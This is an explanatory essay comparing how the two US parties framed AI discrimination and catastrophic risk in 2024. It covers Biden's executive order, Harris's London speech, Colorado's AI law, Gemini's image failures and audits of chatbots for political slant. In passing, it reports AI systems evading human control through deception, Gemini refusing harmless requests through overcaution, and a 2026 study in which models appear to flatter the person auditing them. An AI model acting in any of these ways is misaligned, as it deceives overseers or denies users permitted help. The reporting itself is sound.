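# How Republicans and Democrats framed AI bias and catastrophic risk in the 2024 US election

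## What the parties were arguing about in 2024

Republican Donald Trump ran against Democrat Kamala Harris, Joe Biden's vice president, in the United States presidential election of November 5, 2024. It was the first presidential election since OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 made artificial intelligence (AI) hard for politicians to ignore. People in both parties said that AI could do harm, but they disagreed about which harms counted, who caused them and what the government should do.

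The parties disagreed mostly about bias and catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI systems. Democrats and Republicans tended to mean different things by "bias".

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, addressed both AI bias and catastrophic risk. A president can issue an executive order to federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it just as easily. Trump had signed the first executive order on AI in 2019, according to Fortune's July 2024 overview of the candidates' records. Congress had still passed no broad law on AI by then, so Biden's order was the closest thing to a national AI policy that a candidate could defend or attack.

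### The Biden order

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, opens with eight principles and covers competition, workers, privacy, immigration and the government's own use of AI. The parties argued mostly about its provisions on test reporting for the most powerful models and on civil rights and equity.

The reporting rules applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a large general-purpose model that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans and how they secured them, who held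 the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour.

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster with that capacity would take about eleven and a half days at full use to reach the general training threshold. A résumé screener needs only a tiny fraction of that computing, so it could unfairly reject thousands of people without anyone having to report it under these rules.

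An executive order ordinarily binds agencies, not private firms, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report under it, but they did not need permission to release a model.

The civil rights measures, by contrast, rested on anti-discrimination laws already in force, and most of them told agencies to write guidance or reports. Biden wrote that his administration would not accept AI that further disadvantaged people already "too often denied equal opportunity and justice". He directed the attorney general to coordinate civil rights enforcement and to report on AI in sentencing, bail and policing. The labor secretary had to publish guidance for federal contractors on hiring with AI, and the housing secretary had to explain how tenant-screening software could break fair housing law.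 Biden also wanted agencies to check whether algorithms used in public benefits programs produced "equitable" outcomes and to let people appeal to a human reviewer. These measures reflected what his administration called AI equity, the aim that AI's benefits and harms should fall fairly across groups.

The two strands were never fully separate. The order's definition of red-teaming covers the search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as unexpected behaviour and potential misuse. The plan for the AI Safety Institute also combined the two. Harris announced it two days after the signing, on a trip to London for a summit on AI safety. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department. Its staff would develop tests and benchmarks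 for dangerous capabilities and write technical guidance for regulators on other matters, including labelling AI-generated content and reducing algorithmic discrimination. The institute had no power to make rules itself.

Biden's AI order covered so much that people could praise or condemn it while thinking of different parts. The reactions in July 2024, after Republicans promised in their platform to repeal it, show this. David Brody, of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, defended the order for making agencies test their own systems for bias. Without it, he said in Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024), they would be "flying blind". Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order in the White House, told TIME that repeal would end protections against biased decisions, and also asked whether the Trump campaign really regarded national security safeguards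 as radical liberal ideas.

The critics were just as varied. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz had complained about efforts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D", FLOPs being the operations that the computing threshold counts. His business partner Marc Andreessen objected to the same threshold. Neither complaint concerned tenant screening. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected that Biden had acted alone when he should have worked with Congress. The Republican platform combined a complaint about innovation with one about left-wing ideas. Divyansh Kaushik, a policy specialist at American Policy Ventures, thought that many people would agree with the order once they got down to the details, since he saw it as largely about gathering information. That may be right about the reporting rules, but it is less convincing about the civil rights measures, because Biden was also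 using them to tell agencies what to count as a harm.

### Two meanings of "bias"

When Democrats and civil rights groups called an AI system biased, they usually meant algorithmic discrimination, which is when an automated system leads to worse treatment or outcomes for people of a protected group, such as a race or sex, even if nobody intends it. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, traces the problem to data that does not sufficiently reflect all workers (*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, 2026). Tools built on such data can shut out qualified people because of race, sex, ethnicity or disability. The employer may not notice, because in AI hiring tools the computer's analysis of the data partly determines the criteria.

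Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids intentional discrimination in employment. It also forbids neutral-looking tests that disproportionately exclude people by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, unless the employer can justify them. Lawyers call this disproportionate exclusion disparate impact. The EEOC's *Select Issues*, published in May 2023, explained how employers could check AI hiring tools for it.

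If an automated screener passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women on to an interview, the women's selection rate is about 67 percent of the men's (0.40 / 0.60). Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate generally indicates adverse impact. The screener would have had to pass at least 48 women (0.8 × 60) to meet the threshold.

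A ratio below 0.8 does not make the screener illegal. The employer can still show that it measures something the job requires, but could lose if a comparably effective tool would have excluded fewer women. Buying the software from a vendor is often no defence. A ratio above 0.8 does not guarantee that the screener is legal either, and the EEOC described the rule as "merely a rule of thumb". The ratio does not account for the number of applicants. If the screener had passed 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio would again be 0.67, but chance often produces a gap like that. With a hundred applicants in each group, chance would produce the same gap less than 1% of the time. Courts therefore often prefer tests of statistical significance.

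The legal position has changed since 2024. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. By October the commission had asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

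Republicans who called AI biased usually meant political slant, a tendency to favour one political side in its answers. For example, a chatbot might write a flattering poem about one candidate but decline to write one about the opponent. The four-fifths calculation does not apply here because the chatbot is not selecting anyone, so there are no selection rates to compare. Title VII also does not protect party membership. A tester looking for slant could instead make the same request about politicians from each party and compare the answers, but would also need some view of what an even-handed answer looks like.

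A system can have either kind of bias without the other. The screener in the example may disadvantage women without processing any political content, and a chatbot could lean left or right while treating men and women identically. But the two complaints sometimes conflict. When a developer adjusts a system to even out results between groups, a civil rights advocate may think the change corrects discrimination, while a conservative critic may think it introduces political bias.

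### The four parts of a frame

Scholars of political communication use the concept of framing to analyse such disagreements. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable or memorable in a text, to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example was the "cold war" frame in American news about foreign affairs, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement and American support for the other side as the remedy. A text may contain only some of these parts.

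Entman illustrated how strongly selection can affect people with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. When the researchers described the certain result as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When they described the same result as 400 deaths, only 22 percent did. A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, which matters for a campaign in which few voters read the texts.

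The civil rights passages of the Biden order contain all four parts of a frame. The problem is unequal treatment in hiring, housing and healthcare, and the cause is AI that people have "deployed irresponsibly" on top of existing inequities. The moral judgement is that government must not tolerate this, and the remedy is oversight and enforcement of civil rights law. In the order's reporting rules, the problem is a model that could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control. The cause is what the model can do and who might misuse it, and the remedy is testing and disclosure. These rules contain hardly any moral judgement, so opponents who wanted to argue about values had much more to dispute in the equity passages.

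### The campaign calendar and AI's small place in it

Trump first promised to repeal the order at a rally late in 2023, and Republicans added the promise to their platform on July 8, 2024. (TIME dates the platform to June 8, but that was a Saturday, and Defense One reported that the party adopted it on a Monday.) On July 18, Trump accepted the nomination, with JD Vance, an Ohio senator and former venture capitalist, as his running mate. Democrats were still pressing Biden to step aside that evening (Lucas, 2024). Biden left the race on July 21, 32 days before Harris's acceptance speech (Pentchoukov, Wilson and Akan, 2024).

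| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| November 1, 2023 | Harris presents the order in London; the administration announces the AI Safety Institute |
| July 8, 2024 | Republicans adopt their platform |
| July 18, 2024 | Trump accepts the nomination, with Vance as running mate |
| July 21, 2024 | Biden withdraws |
| August 19, 2024 | Democrats adopt their platform |
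| August 22, 2024 | Harris accepts the nomination |
| November 5, 2024 | Trump wins the election |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes the order |

AI played a very small part in these arguments. At the end of July, Fortune reported that it had become a popular topic of discussion but not a top concern for voters. Trump's 92-minute convention speech contained one remark about AI. According to The American Presidency Project's transcript, he said that AI needs "twice the electricity that's available now in our country", just before complaining about the cost of electric car chargers. GZERO Media's *What do Democrats want for AI?* wrongly reported that he had not mentioned AI at all.

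Harris said hardly more about AI. In CBS News' transcript, *Kamala Harris' full speech at the 2024 DNC* (2024), she promises to "lead the world into the future on space and artificial intelligence" and then moves straight on to competition with China. Her party's platform mentioned AI three times, by GZERO Media's count. Neither nominee used their convention speech to warn about biased algorithms or catastrophe. The argument over those risks took place in Senate hearings, investors' podcasts and advocacy groups' statements, which had smaller audiences that knew more about the subject.

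Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to the US Code note published by Counsel Stack. In another order that month, printed in the Federal Register (2025), he told his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the revoked order. Revocation affected the reporting duty more than the work agencies had already finished, because the duty was continuing and depended directly on the order. Many of the other deadlines had passed by the summer of 2024, and agencies had already issued guidance and at least one final rule, on discrimination by AI in health programmes. An agency can undo a final rule only by going through the rulemaking process again, as Kaushik had pointed out to Defense One during the campaign.

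## Why Democrats treated discrimination and catastrophe as one safety problem

Harris made the fullest case for putting discrimination and catastrophe under one definition of AI safety in a speech at the US Embassy in London on November 1, 2023. She spoke to about 250 guests from companies, universities, civil society and other governments, the day before she was due to take part in British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's summit on AI safety.

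### Harris's argument in London

According to the White House's transcript, Harris began by saying that leaders in government, business and civil society had a duty to protect the public from AI's potential harms and to make sure that everyone could enjoy its benefits. Her argument therefore included fairness before she mentioned any particular risk.

She then fully accepted that AI posed catastrophic risks. She said it could enable cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale or help someone formulate bioweapons that endangered millions of lives. She explained that people often called these threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence. She called them profound and said they demanded global action, but she did not estimate how likely they were.

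But Harris said other threats were already causing harm, and that to many people these "also feel existential". She gave four examples and ended each with a version of the same question. An elderly man loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm; "is that not existential for him?" she asked. An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings that look real). A young father is wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. So much AI-generated falsehood circulates that people cannot tell fact from fiction, and democracy suffers. Harris concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable.

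Of Harris's examples, only the young father is clearly a victim of algorithmic discrimination. The faulty healthcare algorithm might fail patients of every race and sex equally. Harris was thus concerned with a broad range of present harms, including discrimination. This made her position easier to agree with, since someone with no interest in equity policy could still worry about the elderly patient.

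The most quoted step in Harris's argument is also the weakest. Within a few sentences, she moved from harms that "feel existential" to asking whether they were existential. The word refers to the end of humanity in one case and the ruin of one person's life in the other, and using it for both does not show that the two problems belong in the same policy. However, her conclusion has better support that does not depend on the word. If leaders have a duty to protect the public from AI, and AI is already doing serious harm, then a definition of safety limited to mass death leaves out part of their duty. This is a reason to include both kinds of harm, but not to treat them as equally grave, and she never claimed that they were.

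She also traced both kinds of harm to one cause. Without regulation and strong oversight, she said, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing, the safety of communities and the stability of democracies. This let her offer a single remedy, in Entman's sense of the term. She listed the new AI Safety Institute and the reporting of safety tests alongside a programme for reporting unsafe AI in hospitals. Ten philanthropies had committed $200 million to work that included protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. She called the companies' voluntary promises only a first step and asked Congress for legislation.

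It makes sense to address discrimination and catastrophe together if both result from companies releasing systems without testing them properly. That explanation fits the healthcare algorithm well, but it fits the bioweapon less well because that threat also requires an attacker, whose motives have nothing to do with a company's profits.

### "Existential to whom?"

Harris's staff had planned this broader use of the term. About half an hour before she spoke, they gave reporters a background note attributed to an unnamed White House official. Bilbassy-Charters (2023), the trip's pool reporter, passed it on to other journalists in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*.

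The official put defining AI safety first among the speech's three goals. The official acknowledged that many people in the policy debate wanted governments and companies to have an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats. Harris agreed that those risks were profound, but she had often asked "existential to whom?" when speaking about AI, and she was using her time in Britain to draw attention to harms "happening here and now", including bias, discrimination and misinformation.

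That question moves attention from the size of a harm to the people who bear it. The official also asked whose biases go into the code, who gains from rapid adoption and who has had a say in decisions. The official argued that earlier technological changes had often left behind workers, women, communities of colour and people outside the richest countries, so governments should write rules before problems had time to "fester".

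The official used the word "existential" more carefully than Harris later would in her speech. The official described catastrophic risks as existential to humanity, but wrote that present harms "can feel existential to individuals". The official also referred to "both categories of harm". Democrats had put the two under one definition but still distinguished between them.

The argument had political support. Harris had already met consumer, labor and civil rights leaders to talk about AI, and in the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting*, officials spoke of "current and potential risks" together. The day before the London speech, two Democrats in Congress, Representative Sara Jacobs and Senator Edward Markey, urged her in a letter to keep promoting civil rights in AI governance. After the speech, they praised her "inclusive definition of AI safety" in a statement (Office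 of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London*, 2023).

Journalists drew different points from Harris's speech. When she looked likely to become the nominee, Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation* presented her as someone who took existential risk seriously and wanted legislation to address it. Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* (2024) emphasised that she had broadened "existential" beyond human extinction, and Fortune quoted her questions about the patient and the threatened woman. All three accounts are fair. Her definition was politically useful because different audiences could each find their own concern in it, but it didn't help officials decide what to work on first.

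### Scale and irreversibility

People who think catastrophic risk deserves priority have a serious objection to this, because even a small probability of extinction could outweigh a great many wrong insurance decisions. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told TIME that he could not ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI would end humanity, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024). With about eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to eight million expected deaths, not counting anyone who would have been born later. Beyer picked the number to make a point, and nobody has measured the real one.

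Calling both kinds of harm "existential" also hides a difference in whether anyone can correct them. A patient can appeal and a court can release a prisoner, although the patient and the prisoner may not get back what they lost. Legislators can amend a rule on hiring software after seeing how it works. Nobody could do any of this after extinction. A government can therefore learn how to regulate résumé screeners partly by trial and error, but it has to prevent an extinction-level accident the first time.

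Defenders of Harris's definition can answer that present harms are certain, that they fall on identifiable people, and that dealing with them builds institutions that later risks will need. Harms of this kind are certain, but their scale is not. Harris gave no figures, and the people in her examples were types, not named victims. Certainty is a good reason to act without waiting for a forecast, but it does not settle how to divide a limited budget, because an unlikely event can still deserve more money if it is bad enough.

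Being able to identify the victims matters more for applying the law than for adding up the harm. Harris said in London that existing laws already applied to AI companies, so a person wronged by an algorithm may have a claim under them. The government owes that person a remedy now, whatever it thinks about the long-term future.

The point about institutions is the most promising of the three, but comparing the selection rates of men and women does not teach someone to judge whether a model could help make a pathogen. The parts that can carry over are more general: a requirement to test systems before use, officials who understand the results, and a public record of which systems are in use.

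### Rules for the government's own AI

On March 28, 2024, Harris announced three binding requirements for federal agencies, according to the White House's transcript. Agencies had to verify that their AI tools did not endanger people's rights or safety. Every year they had to publish a list of their AI systems, with an assessment of the risks and an explanation of how they were managing them. Each agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer with the authority to oversee all the AI it used.

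Her example was a veterans' hospital that wanted to use AI to help doctors diagnose patients. The Department of Veterans Affairs would first have to show that the tool did not produce racially biased diagnoses. This is a better argument for the combined definition than anything she said in London. If a diagnostic tool misses a disease more often in Black patients, its bias makes it unsafe for them.

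The March rules support the institutional argument only in part, because they do less to address catastrophe. They covered AI that agencies used themselves, so a company could build a model that could provide dangerous biological information without being subject to them. The administration relied on the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order to cover such models. An agency with a chief AI officer and an AI inventory would be somewhat better prepared for a dangerous system than one without, but it would still need different experts to test it.

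### Colorado's attempt to prevent algorithmic discrimination

In Colorado, where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature, lawmakers went further and placed duties on private companies. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024.

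The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) used "high-risk" to describe AI systems that play a substantial part in consequential decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a home, rather than systems that could cause a catastrophe. It defined algorithmic discrimination as any use of AI that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. The word "impact" extended the definition beyond intentional discrimination to disparate impact, and "unlawful" tied it to existing law. The main change was that companies had to look for discrimination in advance.

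If an employer in Denver had bought the screener from the earlier example, which passes far fewer women than men, the 2024 law would have required both the vendor and the employer to take reasonable care to protect job applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination. The vendor could earn a legal presumption that it had taken such care by, among other things, disclosing known risks and giving the employer what it needed for an impact assessment. The employer could earn the same presumption by completing that assessment, running a risk management programme and reviewing the system every year. The employer also had to tell applicants about the system, let them correct wrong data and let them appeal, to a human reviewer if technically feasible. A company that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the state attorney general, who alone could enforce the law.

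None of these duties took effect. Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed the law, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. State officials worried about innovation and competition. Attempts to amend the law failed in 2025, but legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block enforcement. It argued that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reported. A federal court issued a temporary restraining order on April 27 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

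Colorado lawmakers then replaced the law by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed the new version on May 14. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) notes that lawmakers left out the bias audits and a provision on diversity, equity and inclusion that the Justice Department had challenged. They also removed every reference to algorithmic discrimination. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the new law drops the duty to prevent such discrimination and states that Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws apply to automated decisions.

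The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) requires companies, from January 1, 2027, to tell people when they are dealing with an automated decision-making system. After an adverse decision, the company has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the system played. People can ask the company to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision. If someone sues for discrimination under existing law, the act governs how courts divide fault between the system's developer and the company using it.

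These rights help someone whom a system rejected because of a mistake in her file. They help much less with the screener. A woman it rejects will see her own result, but not that it passed 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. Only someone with the totals can calculate those rates, and the 2024 law would have given the employer a strong reason to calculate them before anyone complained.

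The sponsors still spoke about discrimination. At the signing, Senate President James Coleman said he had once applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing, then got the same job two weeks later when he applied as James. He said technology should not do that either. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the original "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead" of his time. The pressure from xAI and the Trump administration came late. Polis had been asking for changes for two years, so the law's troubles began among Colorado's own Democrats.

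### What Democrats promised in their platform

The national party combined discrimination and safety testing again in its 2024 platform, though in more restrained language than Harris had used. Secondary accounts differ on how much of the platform covers AI. The text that the Democratic National Committee (2024) published for the convention has a seven-paragraph section on AI and further references in its foreign policy chapter, so GZERO Media's count of three mentions is wrong. Miller and Iyer (2024), in *US Election*, come closer by listing ten AI promises, but that is slightly too many, because some of the items describe work the administration had already done.

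Democrats wrote that AI could deepen "discrimination, bias, and other abuses" in justice, healthcare, education and housing. They mostly responded by citing what they had already done. The White House had published a set of principles, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and federal agencies had issued guidance. The closest they came to a new commitment was promising "heightened protections" in sectors such as healthcare, financial services and housing, but they did not say what these would be.

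Democrats promised workers a voice in how their employers used AI and a fair share of any economic gains. These promises followed the principles for AI at work that the Labor Department set out in May, when the White House published *Biden-Harris Administration Unveils Critical Steps to Protect Workers* (2024). Democrats also promised to ban voice impersonations.

For powerful models, Democrats pointed to the AI Safety Institute, which was to set standards for extensive testing "to ensure safety before public release". They promised to invest in the institute so it could create benchmarks and best practices for evaluating "dangerous capabilities". They did not say that a company would have to take a test, let alone pass one, before releasing a model.

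The AI section of the Democratic platform does not use the words "existential" or "catastrophic", though Democrats called climate change "existential" elsewhere in the platform. The foreign policy chapter comes closest to covering the full spectrum of AI risks that Harris described. In it, Democrats hoped that AI would bring progress "without creating new national security risks and societal divisions". They also mentioned a common approach with Britain's AI Safety Institute and possible work with China on guardrails for the safe use of AI.

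The platform is weak evidence of what Harris would have done. Its drafters finished it in July, before Biden withdrew, and delegates approved a text that still named him as the candidate, as WHYY's *Democrats approve a platform that mentions Biden’s ‘second term’* (2024) reported. The AI section's promises begin with "President Biden's second term". The platform does show what the party was comfortable saying about AI in an election year. The drafters put AI in a chapter on the "unity agenda", which Biden presented as a set of challenges shared by Americans of both parties.

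### Critics who wanted more

The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for binding safety rules, thought the platform recognised the danger but offered no serious plan to address it. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had asked at a forum in December 2023 whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen or could surpass the most capable humans. Yet the group found almost nothing enforceable in the seven paragraphs apart from the ban on voice impersonations. The institute's guidelines were voluntary. The group argued that nobody relies on voluntary guidelines to keep food safe or aeroplanes in the air, and that a single company willing to race ahead could undo the restraint of the others.

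The complaint is accurate about the platform but less fair to the administration as a whole, because the Biden order required companies to report their test results, though not to meet a standard. The group wanted Congress to require safety measures of every company, and noted that four Democratic senators, including Richard Blumenthal and Amy Klobuchar, had already acknowledged the need for mandatory outside evaluations.

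Civil rights and technology groups on the left worried, by contrast, that their own party's leaders would trade away protections against present harms. They mainly criticized the AI roadmap that Schumer and three other senators, two of them Republicans, published in May 2024. The senators proposed raising federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year and left most of the detailed lawmaking to Senate committees. A coalition that included the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, replied with a "shadow report", objecting that the senators had been generous to industry but had offered little against the discrimination people already faced.

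The senators did address civil rights, in that they wanted existing laws to apply effectively to AI. Colorado settled on roughly the same approach two years later. The senators' critics wanted new, enforceable duties. The need for Republican votes probably explains part of this difference. Schumer could find Republican partners much more easily for research funding and national security than for rules on equity, which some Republicans would soon try to outlaw.

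The two groups of critics disagreed about which harm their allies were neglecting, but they made much the same complaint about the remedy. In London, Harris had called on Congress to pass legislation covering the full spectrum of AI risk. By the time of the convention, Congress had not passed a law on either AI discrimination or AI catastrophe.

### "You're on your own"

Democrats had no statute to defend, so they campaigned on the order. Alondra Nelson and Ami Fields-Meyer argued against repealing it on July 22, 2024, the day after Biden left the race. Both had advised Biden and Harris on technology and attended the London speech. They were defending policies they had helped to make. Nelson had led the work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and Fields-Meyer had developed parts of the order that protect vulnerable people.

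Nelson and Fields-Meyer (2024) argued in *The AI Dangers of a Second Trump Presidency* that the order told agencies to use their existing powers against harms "both current and looming". Their example of a current harm was tenant-screening algorithms that "have been shown to discriminate" against qualified people. They were less certain about their example of a looming harm, AI tools that "some have worried" could help to engineer dangerous biological materials.

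Discussing what repeal would mean, they wrote that think tanks allied with Trump had drawn up plans to let the companies that profit from AI assess its safety. They summed up the Republican message as "You're on your own" and the Democratic one as "We have your back". Their examples included a patient whom an AI system denies healthcare benefits, a worker under automated surveillance, a victim of AI-enabled fraud and a teenage girl whose face someone has put into deepfake nudes.

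The slogan exaggerates the legal effect of repeal, since Title VII and the laws against fraud would stay in force. But people stood to lose the help of agencies that were working out how those laws applied to new tools and telling employers, landlords and insurers what they expected. That help may matter more than a right to sue for a person who does not know that an algorithm rejected her.

Nelson and Fields-Meyer accepted Harris's full spectrum of harms when they described the policy. But when they tried to show readers what Trump might take away, in the "on your own" passage, they used only harms to individuals and left out bioweapons and AI systems beyond human control. That was a sensible choice for an election, because voters can imagine an insurer refusing to pay for treatment and can easily see which government agency might step in.

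## The Republican charge that AI was being made politically biased

Many Republicans thought that officials like Nelson and Fields-Meyer were part of the problem. They argued that technology companies and the Biden administration were tuning AI models to favour progressive views, and that rules against bias and misinformation let the government influence the models' output. They concluded that a president who cared about free speech would have to repeal those rules, starting with the Biden order.

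### From a rally in Iowa to a House report

On December 2, 2023, Trump told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that on his first day back in office he would cancel Biden's executive order on AI and stop anyone from using AI "to censor the speech of American citizens". According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he also claimed that Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's homeland security secretary, had used AI to censor political speech. Other Republicans had attacked federal funding for iVerify, a United Nations programme that helps developing countries identify false claims.

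Trump was talking about AI as a censorship tool, software that helps someone find and remove what people post. The Republican platform came closer to the separate question of whether a chatbot's own answers are slanted. The R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* reproduces the plank, in which Republicans promised to repeal an order that "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology" and to support "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" in its place. Convention delegates approved the text on July 15, 2024, a week after party officials adopted it, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*.

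In two sentences, Republicans supplied all four parts of a frame as Entman defines it: a problem (hindered innovation and imposed ideas), a cause (Biden), a moral judgement ("dangerous") and a remedy (repeal). They did not give an example of a radical idea or explain what human flourishing would require of an AI developer.

Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee made their fullest case only after the election, in *Censorship's Next Frontier*, a staff report of December 18, 2024. Representative Hageman, in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, describes it as the sequel to a report from that February. The February report criticised the National Science Foundation for giving universities and non-profits multimillion-dollar grants to develop "AI-powered censorship and propaganda tools". *Censorship's Next Frontier* addressed the AI models themselves. It treated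 the administration's calls for equity and less biased outputs as pressure on private developers, and recommended keeping the government out of companies' decisions about misinformation and bias.

Republicans were drawing on an older dispute about social media. In a Senate Commerce Committee document, critics of the Biden administration argued that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had become a "censorship agency" and that officials who had focused on social media were now turning to AI. The social media precedent was weaker than these critics suggested. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected claims that the government had pressured platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election (Michigan Public, 2025). It ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals, and it did not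 decide how much pressure would be unconstitutional.

The Biden order did give officials a possible way to influence what models say, because the red-team results that companies had to report could include discriminatory outputs. A developer that expects officials to read its results may adjust its model's answers to avoid trouble. But the order set no standard for a model's opinions, so any such pressure would have been indirect.

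### What went wrong with Gemini

The best-known example came from Google's Gemini chatbot in February 2024. Some users who asked for pictures of historical scenes got Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for images of white people, as Gizmodo (2024) reported. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people on February 22, three weeks after launching it.

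Image generators learn from large collections of captioned pictures and tend to repeat the patterns in them. If most pictures captioned "doctor" show white men, a request for a doctor will usually produce a white man. A developer can compensate by training the model further or by altering the request before the model receives it. Gemini passed requests to a separate image model, Imagen 2, so one likely explanation is that the chatbot added words about ethnicity or gender to requests that didn't specify them. Adding such words works for "someone walking a dog" but not for "a German soldier in 1943", because the country and year already limit who could plausibly be in the picture.

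Google's account was less detailed but compatible with this. Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. He said the tuning failed to account for cases "that should clearly not show a range", and that Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and called this completely unacceptable, according to a memo quoted by Michigan Public (2024). He promised better evaluations and more red-teaming, which Biden had also asked of AI developers.

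Google thus admitted that it had deliberately diversified its pictures, but not that it had meant to falsify history or exclude anyone. Many conservatives objected to the diversification itself. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described the images as "often downplaying or even ignoring White people". Republicans kept citing the episode long after Google apologised. Vance, by then vice president, recalled it at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, mocking the idea that George Washington was Black. Trump cited it that July, without naming Google, as an example of a developer putting diversity ahead of accuracy.

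Gemini's pictures of Vikings are good evidence that tuning for diversity can make a system produce falsehoods, but poor evidence of a general lean towards one party, because they don't involve political issues such as taxes or abortion.

### How researchers measured political slant

Researchers had been finding such a lean in text since shortly after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023, Hartmann and colleagues gave ChatGPT the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire, and its answers placed it in the left-libertarian quadrant. The same year, Santurkar and colleagues compared several models' answers with opinion surveys and found them closer to the answers of educated liberals than to those of the general public. Companies have since replaced the models tested in these studies.

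In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) repeated this kind of test on six newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their largest test used 1,540 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. For each question, they calculated whether a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

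Suppose 80 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans support a policy, and a model supports it 70 percent of the time. The model is 10 points from the Democrats and 40 from the Republicans, so it counts as closer to the Democrats. For the many survey questions with more than two possible answers, the researchers used a more general measure, the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how many answers would have to change, and by how much, for two groups to match.

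All six models were closer to Democrats on most questions. Depending on the model, this was true of 57 to 63 percent of all questions and 75 to 82 percent of the 293 that divided the parties most. The models also leaned left on the Political Compass Test and a shorter Pew questionnaire.

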